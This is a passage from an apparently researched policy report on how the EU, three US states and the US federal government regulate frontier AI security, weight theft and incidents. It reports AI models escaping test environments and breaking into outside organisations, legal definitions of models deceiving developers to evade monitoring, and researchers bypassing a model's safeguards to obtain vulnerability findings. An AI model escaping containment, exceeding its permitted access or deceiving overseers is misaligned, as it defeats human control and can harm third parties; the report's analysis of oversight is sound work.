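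Article 55 binds Meta as much as the others. Signing the Code only changes how a developer shows that it complies. A signatory can point to the Code's measures, while a company that hasn't signed has to show that its own methods are adequate. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. If a signatory misses one of the Code's deadlines, the Commission would still have to establish that it breached the Act.

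Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that sign the code can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. A developer can refuse to sign without breaking any law, but it will probably spend more time answering questions.

### The powers in force since August 2026

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do |
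|---|---|---|
| Information | 91 | Demand technical documents, Model Reports and other evidence |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so |
| Measures | 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Fines | 101 | Impose up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The percentage exceeds the fixed amount once turnover passes €500 million. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. A developer can also be fined for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model.

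The Commission can evaluate a model when documents leave questions unanswered, or when its Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, issues an alert about systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for source code, model weights, access to the servers that host the model, and every level of access that employees have. The experts must be independent of the developer and have adequate security themselves.

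The Commission can make a developer switch off logs of the Commission's own access where this is necessary to protect the evaluation, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them. This could weaken security, because logs are one of the few ways to detect the copying of weights. An attacker who took over an evaluator's account while the logs were off might leave no trace on the developer's side. The Commission could reduce this danger by testing through an interface that never exposes the weights and by keeping its own logs.

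The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market, if a risk is urgent and a breach seems likely on first examination. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), these procedures took effect on 10 August, and the Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine.

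A recall would work well against misuse by customers, because the developer can stop offering the model, but a recall can't prevent the use of copies that somebody has already stolen or lawfully downloaded.

### Dialogue before orders

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page of answers for companies, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice" for the AI Office. In these discussions, which began in 2025, AI Office staff clarify questions with developers and press them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. If these discussions aren't sufficient, the office may use its formal powers.

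The Act also provides for a more formal "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests access to a model or orders a developer to act. In this dialogue, a developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes legally binding, much as companies do in EU competition cases. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen proceedings it has closed.

Talking first has advantages, because a developer can often fix a weakness in less time than a legal dispute would take, and its engineers may be more candid when they aren't preparing for a fine. But outsiders can't see what a developer promised in a private meeting or whether it followed through. Christoph warns that if the dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the AI Office is unwilling to confront them.

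### The first requests

The AI Office used its formal powers within weeks of gaining them. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler writes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

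The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to dozens of companies. MLex, a regulatory news service, puts the number at more than 30, in the US, Europe and Asia. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that some advanced developers received no request. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

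Virkkunen said in two speeches in October that the requests covered security, evaluation by outsiders, and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions included whether models run in environments that they can't break out of, so the AI Office was asking about a model that acts against its developer as well as about thieves. On 9 October the European Commission also convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

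On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins by their models. Constantin writes that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the report two days later. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and the Commission had asked whether the break-ins affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Neither company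 had been found in breach, and a formal investigation could still end without a fine.

### Does the Act reach internal tests?

Both companies' models broke out during tests, and the Act exempts research activities, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over these incidents. In September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported similar doubts among legal experts, while the EU maintained that its existing rules were sufficient.

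Under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, a model's life begins at the start of its main training run, and developers must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously from then on. On this reading, the rules already apply to a model when its developer tests it before release. Bloomberg's sources also thought that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

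The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's courts could reject it. The Code supports that interpretation by covering development before release, and both companies have signed it, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. When the models broke into other organisations, Article 55 already applied, but the Commission could not yet impose fines, a power it gained on 2 August.

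The Commission may be able to avoid part of the dispute, because both companies sell models in the EU and must manage the risks of those models whether or not a particular test was exempt. The AI Office could ask how each company revised its Framework after the incidents, and whether its released models might behave in the same way. Those questions would be about how the companies manage products on the market, which the research exemption doesn't protect. This approach would be weaker if a developer kept its most dangerous model for its own use.

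Whether the exemption covers all work before release matters even more for theft than for escapes. If it does, the duty to protect the weights would begin only after the period when they are most valuable to a thief because rivals have nothing comparable.

### How well the design works

The developer writes the threat model, so it can draw on knowledge of its own systems that no regulator has, but it can also leave out threats that are expensive to defend against. The AI Office can look for such omissions by comparing many developers' files, which no single company can do. If nine developers list distillation as a threat and a tenth doesn't, the omission will be obvious. Comparison won't reveal a threat that all of them overlook, however, and in 2026 several leading developers underestimated their own models at about the same time.

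Under Article 55, the AI Office has to argue about adequacy with each developer separately. It would find it easier to challenge a weak file if it defined a minimum attacker that developers must defend against. For example, it could require every model above a certain tier to withstand attackers up to at least RAND's level 3, including employees with access to the weights. Car makers must all consider the same list of threats, and nuclear operators must all be able to defeat the same attacker.

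The fines could change what developers spend on security, but only if the AI Office finds weaknesses before thieves do. In the earlier example, a control costs $50 million a year and is worth $20 million a year to the developer because it lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. If the developer has a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. If it expects that fine only after a theft, the control is worth $26 million a year, which is still less than it costs. If it faces more than a 5 per cent chance each year of the same fine just for lacking the control, buying the control is cheaper than going without it.

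That chance depends on how closely the AI Office can examine companies. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request in August. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

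The shortage is less severe than in the chemical programme, because only a few companies train the most dangerous models. But the staff have to assess biological, cyber and other risks as well as the protection of weights. The procedures for evaluating models also don't mention staged thefts like the mock attacks at nuclear plants. The AI Office will depend heavily on security reviews that developers commission themselves, and on employees who use the European Commission's new whistleblower channel to report what is missing from the files.

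## The California, New York and Illinois laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make a frontier AI developer's promises about safety and security legally binding. The largest developers must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue for a fine if they don't. Unlike the EU's AI Office, no state official has the power under these laws to object that a developer's security is inadequate.

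### One template, three states

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, and asked a working group to propose a policy instead. SB 53 is based on the group's report. A California State Assembly committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor" in an analysis. Legislators narrowed it further before passing it, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025).

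New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after negotiating changes with legislators. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced the original text with one very close to California's. Illinois followed in early July with SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three laws use the same core template.

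All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's original threshold. Further training counts towards the total. Most of the duties, including the framework, apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train an equally dangerous model without having to write down how it protects the weights. It would still have to report serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

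| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What it must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
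| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

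All three laws cover the same ten subjects. A developer must describe how it uses recognised standards, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, chooses protections and reviews them before releasing a model or using it widely in-house. It must also cover outside assessors, updates to the framework, security of the weights, incident response, internal governance and the risks of using its own models.

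Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the list doesn't require the developer to name the attackers it plans to stop. A developer could therefore comply without publishing a full threat model.

The frameworks must address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The oversight condition leaves a gap for misuse. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, a developer could argue that a human was overseeing the model and that the risk falls outside the definition.

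### How a promise becomes binding

Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The developer decides what to promise in the framework, but breaking a promise violates state law and is punishable by a civil fine. The law also bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

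Suppose one developer commits in its framework to having a second person approve every copy of the weights, while another commits only to "appropriate access controls". If an employee at each company then copies the weights without approval, the first company has clearly broken its framework, but the second can argue that its controls were appropriate even though they failed. A developer that fears fines therefore has a reason to write vaguely. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" should limit this, depending on how strictly the state interprets it.

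The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005 per cent, while the EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. But the laws don't define what counts as a single violation. If the first company's staff skipped the second approval 60 times and a court counted each lapse separately, the maximum fine would be $60 million in California and $178 million in New York. The second company might owe nothing because it promised less.

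A developer can also weaken the promises in its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to accept the justification, and the change can take effect before the public learns of it. By contrast, a nuclear operator in the United States needs the regulator's permission before it makes a security plan less effective. The duty to explain still has some value. Anthropic was acting under a voluntary policy when it stopped promising to defend the weights against employees with access to them. A developer that made the same change today to the framework the law requires would have to give a public reason.

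Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state. In the EU, companies that follow the Code of Practice send the AI Office an unredacted copy.

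Of the three states, New York can most easily expand its requirements. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the new office may write rules on further reporting and publication, and could require developers to send it their frameworks. But this power seems to cover only information, so the office probably can't set a minimum level of security.

From 1 January 2027, large developers must also register in New York and Illinois before developing or operating a frontier model there. To register, they must name their owners and contacts and pay a share of the state's costs. Registration resembles a licence, but developers don't have to prove that they are secure. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day.

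### What the laws require for model weights

All three laws use the same words about theft, requiring the framework to describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" against anyone, inside or outside the company, who might alter or transfer them without permission. Insiders clearly include employees like the bribed researcher from the first section, so a framework that left them out would be incomplete.

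The word "unreleased" is harder to interpret, because none of the laws defines it. If it describes the weights, a developer must cover every model whose weights it hasn't published, including those that customers use through its servers. If it describes the model, the duty ends when the developer starts selling access. Elsewhere, the laws require a developer to publish the "release date of the frontier model", which seems to mean the date customers can first use it. That supports the second, narrower reading.

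On the narrower reading, a developer's best-selling model would fall outside the clause even if its weights were still secret and worth stealing. Most developers would presumably protect those weights anyway, probably on the same servers. But a state that wanted to fine a developer for neglecting them would have to find another promise the developer had broken. The EU's Code of Practice avoids this problem by keeping the duty in force until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

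Even where the clause applies, it sets no minimum level of protection. A developer could comply by describing protections that would stop only an amateur and then implementing them. On RAND's scale of security levels, a company that promised level 1 and met it would be in a better legal position than one that promised level 4 but reached only level 3.

### Few incidents have to be reported

In all three states, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a researcher steals a copy and sells it to a foreign company, her employer doesn't have to report the theft until somebody has been hurt, which may be a year after the sale. An earlier version of SB 53 was broader, but legislators limited some types of incident to those that caused actual harm.

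Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if that risk has materialised. The fourth type, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

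Most of the 2026 incidents would probably not qualify. The people who used Mythos Preview without permission never reached the weights, and distillation takes only a model's answers. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI's models did escape their test environment, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. Lawyers could dispute whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely found a hole in its network.

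The states will publish anonymised totals of the incidents they review, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A low total will be weak evidence that developers are secure, because the definition of an incident leaves out so much.

### Reports on models used in-house

California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries matter because staff can work with a powerful model for months before its release, and some of the worst failures in 2026 involved unreleased models. New York and Illinois have similar rules.

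Developers normally submit these summaries every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state, but in New York and Illinois it needs the state's agreement. All three states exempt the summaries from public records requests, so a developer can be more candid than in a published framework. But the state receives a developer's summary of its own assessment, and the laws don't give officials a right to see the evidence behind it. The laws also don't define "internal use", so a developer might argue that testing a model isn't the same as using it.

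The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, has tried to devise one format for these reports that would satisfy all the regimes. A common format would spare developers from writing the same assessment several times and let officials compare companies. But a state expects a short summary every quarter, while the EU's Code of Practice calls for much fuller documents. The simplest solution might be to write the full version first and shorten it for the states.

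States could also share the reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. This looks feasible because New York's office sits within the state's financial regulator and is allowed to pass reports to other government bodies. Sharing would most help states that have no reporting law of their own.

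### The Illinois audit

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the audit's result. However, the developer also chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year, so an auditor that wants to keep its client still has a reason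 to be lenient.

Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer may make them read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. This is sensible, since thieves would have good reason to target an auditor's laptop if it held security plans.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. It must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in service and for five years afterward.

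The law requires the company to follow its framework, so the auditor has to check what the company did as well as what it wrote. For example, if the framework requires a second person to approve every export of the weights, the auditor might check 200 exports from the log and find that 12 had no second approval. Outsiders had no such figure for the exceptions that Anthropic acknowledged in 2025.

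The audit can't show whether two approvals are enough to stop a theft, and the law doesn't require the auditor to test this by acting as the bribed employee and trying to get the file out. A developer that promised little and did it would get a clean report, while one that promised RAND's level 4 and fell slightly short would have to publish its deviations, even if its weights were much safer. Anyone comparing two developers would therefore need to read their frameworks alongside the audits.

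Nuclear operators also write their own plans, but a regulator approves them first, so compliance gives some assurance that the protection is adequate. The nearest substitute in Illinois is the auditor's assessment of internal controls, which a determined auditor could use to criticise a weak system as well as a neglected one.

California and Illinois also rely on employees to report problems. A developer may not punish staff who handle critical safety risks for telling the authorities about a violation or a serious danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. Neither state sends inspectors, so these employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has ignored its framework.

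### Complaints and lawsuits in California

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws already in force. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation of a breach. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the framework required models at that level to have special safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

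OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report published with the model had clarified it. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

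The dispute shows how much can depend on the wording of a company's framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. If a developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model, its promises will be hard to enforce. Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston thought a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and California does not appear to have announced any fine under SB 53 since.

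California has moved faster on the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quotes him as saying his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

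In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the suit blames the break-in on this lack of safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges public nuisance and deceptive claims about safety.

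The case isn't necessarily a test of SB 53, because public nuisance is a much older legal ground and deceptive claims can break ordinary consumer law. SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws intact. In a nuisance case, a court can ask whether a company's conduct was unreasonable, regardless of what the company promised in its framework, and can order it to stop. If Bonta wins on that ground, the courts may give California something like the minimum standard that its legislature left out, but developers would learn what the standard was only after breaking it.

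### Transparency first, or a minimum standard

Two think tanks examined the state laws in autumn 2026, and both favoured starting with transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The US chemical programme's outdated cyber guidance supports this view.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, start from a dilemma. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence for better rules, by trusting companies to design their own protections while public bodies verify what the companies report. They call it a "critical first step". (One of the writers has since joined the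 California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

Carnegie's argument depends on the law producing good evidence, which so far is doubtful. SB 53 gives no agency the right to inspect a developer or test a model, so California must trust developers with little means of verifying what they say. The law's definition of incidents also misses most of what went wrong in 2026, so legislators won't learn much from the incidents reported under it. Singer and colleagues recognise part of this, and want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

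Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants binding standards. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 contains no minimum safety measures and is hard to update. California's technology department must recommend changes to the main definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. ARI preferred New York's original RAISE Act, which required reasonable cyber security protections and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. New York replaced those duties before they took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

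In August 2026 the think tank ARI (2026) proposed minimum federal standards for a handful of well-resourced developers, with the government itself checking compliance. Congress could instead override the state laws without replacing them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another think tank, finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

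Bailey's objection to prescriptive rules is strong against a fixed list of controls but much weaker against a performance standard, such as a rule that no single employee can remove the weights of a dangerous model. Under such a rule, the developer could change its methods every month, and the auditor in Illinois could check them against the standard as well as the developer's own promises.

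## US federal action: an export-control letter and pending bills

No US federal law requires a frontier AI developer to write a threat model or follow a security plan. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic, and the company shut down two of its models worldwide within hours. The White House has otherwise relied on voluntary agreements. A bill in the House of Representatives would set federal rules and override the state laws.

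### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

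Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic. The letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model, and Commerce counted giving a foreign national access as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic inside the United States. Reuters (2026), which saw a copy of the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

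Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute and lost access at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

The staff rule was a crude defence against spies because it covered a foreign engineer whose job was to repair the safeguards, but not an American who secretly worked for a foreign government. The select agent rules, which require a background check on each person who handles a dangerous pathogen, are closer to what an AI developer needs.

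Lutnick eased the restrictions two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place until a third letter lifted all the controls, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

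| Date in 2026 | Event | Statement that confirms the date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic's account of 30 June |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic suspends both models | Anthropic's statement that day |
| 26 June | Commerce partly exempts Mythos 5 | Lutnick's second letter |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | Lutnick's third letter and Anthropic's account |
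| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 | Anthropic's update |

*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter from members of Congress to Lutnick, also dates the licence requirement to 12 June.

### No agreed standard to apply

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official believed the company's response to the government's concerns had led to the controls. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. When it later tested other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the same demonstration of an attack.

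Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. It also reports that Commerce's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the company's account of the evidence.

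A security plan agreed in advance between Anthropic and the government could have settled much of this. For example, it could have required the company to suspend a model if a bypass gave users dangerous help that older models could not. Officials could then have tried the same requests on an older model, compared the answers and reached a decision that afternoon. Without such a rule, Anthropic couldn't know what would lead to a shutdown or what would end it.

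Anthropic is drafting a scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate each bypass on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. A shared scale would help, but the companies would be writing the criteria used to judge their own products, and officials would not have to use them.

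The department also moved quickly because it skipped interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control agency, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licences. The NRC also acted by order after September 2001, but it then approved revised security plans, so plant operators knew what they had to do.

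### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

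Both grounds have weaknesses. The military intelligence rule concerns named countries, but the letter covered nationals of every foreign country, including close allies. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

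Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the difficulty to what a customer receives. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce could respond that customers can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to handing over finished software, which the rules on foreign nationals do not treat as an export even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. That comparison is less reassuring now that developers have reported distillation involving millions of exchanges. Even so, an answer is not a release of the model just because rivals can use the model's answers to imitate it.

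The department's case would be stronger for the weights, which the essay says are probably technology under the rules. A regulation from January 2025 would have controlled exports of some weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. A licence requirement does little against theft, because thieves would ignore it. It could stop a developer from sending weights to an unsafe data centre abroad, but it would not set rules for guarding them in the United States.

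An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on that argument, and the department could use the same method again.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security ten days before the letter. It directs agencies to strengthen government networks and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the repair of software flaws. It also covers the most capable models before their release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, directs the head of the National Security Agency to use a classified test to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models".

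A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government must arrange suitable protection for the model during that access, including against insiders. But the order sets no security standard for the developer's own servers, where someone could steal the weights long before the 30 days begin.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. Lutnick's letter did not formally contradict this, because he relied on older export laws. A developer that read the order on 2 June could still reasonably have been surprised by the letter on 12 June.

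Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on it on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Smaller developers worried that the government would favour the large companies at the briefing.

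Some secrecy is justified, since a published cyber test could help developers train models to pass it. The NRC also keeps the details of its design basis threat secret, but the plant operators that must meet it know them. An AI developer that was not briefed could not know whether the framework applied to it.

The framework may also be less voluntary in practice than on paper. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners. It did so at the government's request and called this a short-term step. When a member of Congress asked Kessler what would make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Developers therefore have a strong reason to volunteer if they want to avoid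 action like that of 12 June.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

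The companies agreed to introduce "robust internal controls" and to hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board will consider the auditors' reports. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists a fourth commitment, to set up dedicated oversight teams. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the controls include protection against unintended access to systems, which is relevant both to theft and to models breaking out of tests.

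An auditor under the accord, who asks whether controls work, could learn more than an auditor in Illinois, who checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The accord's auditor could, for instance, test the controls by trying to copy a worthless file as large as the model's weights. But a company could choose an auditor who only reads documents, and no minimum level of protection applies.

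Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. No court can enforce a moral obligation, so a company that ignored the accord would face only embarrassment or the government's displeasure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Lau and colleagues note that a *New York Times* article published on the day of the signing described OpenAI executives as dismissing staff warnings about lax supervision of tests so that releases would not be delayed. A board committee would help in such a case only if the warnings reached it.

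The accord does leave room for governments to turn its steps into law later.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would go much further than the accord. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

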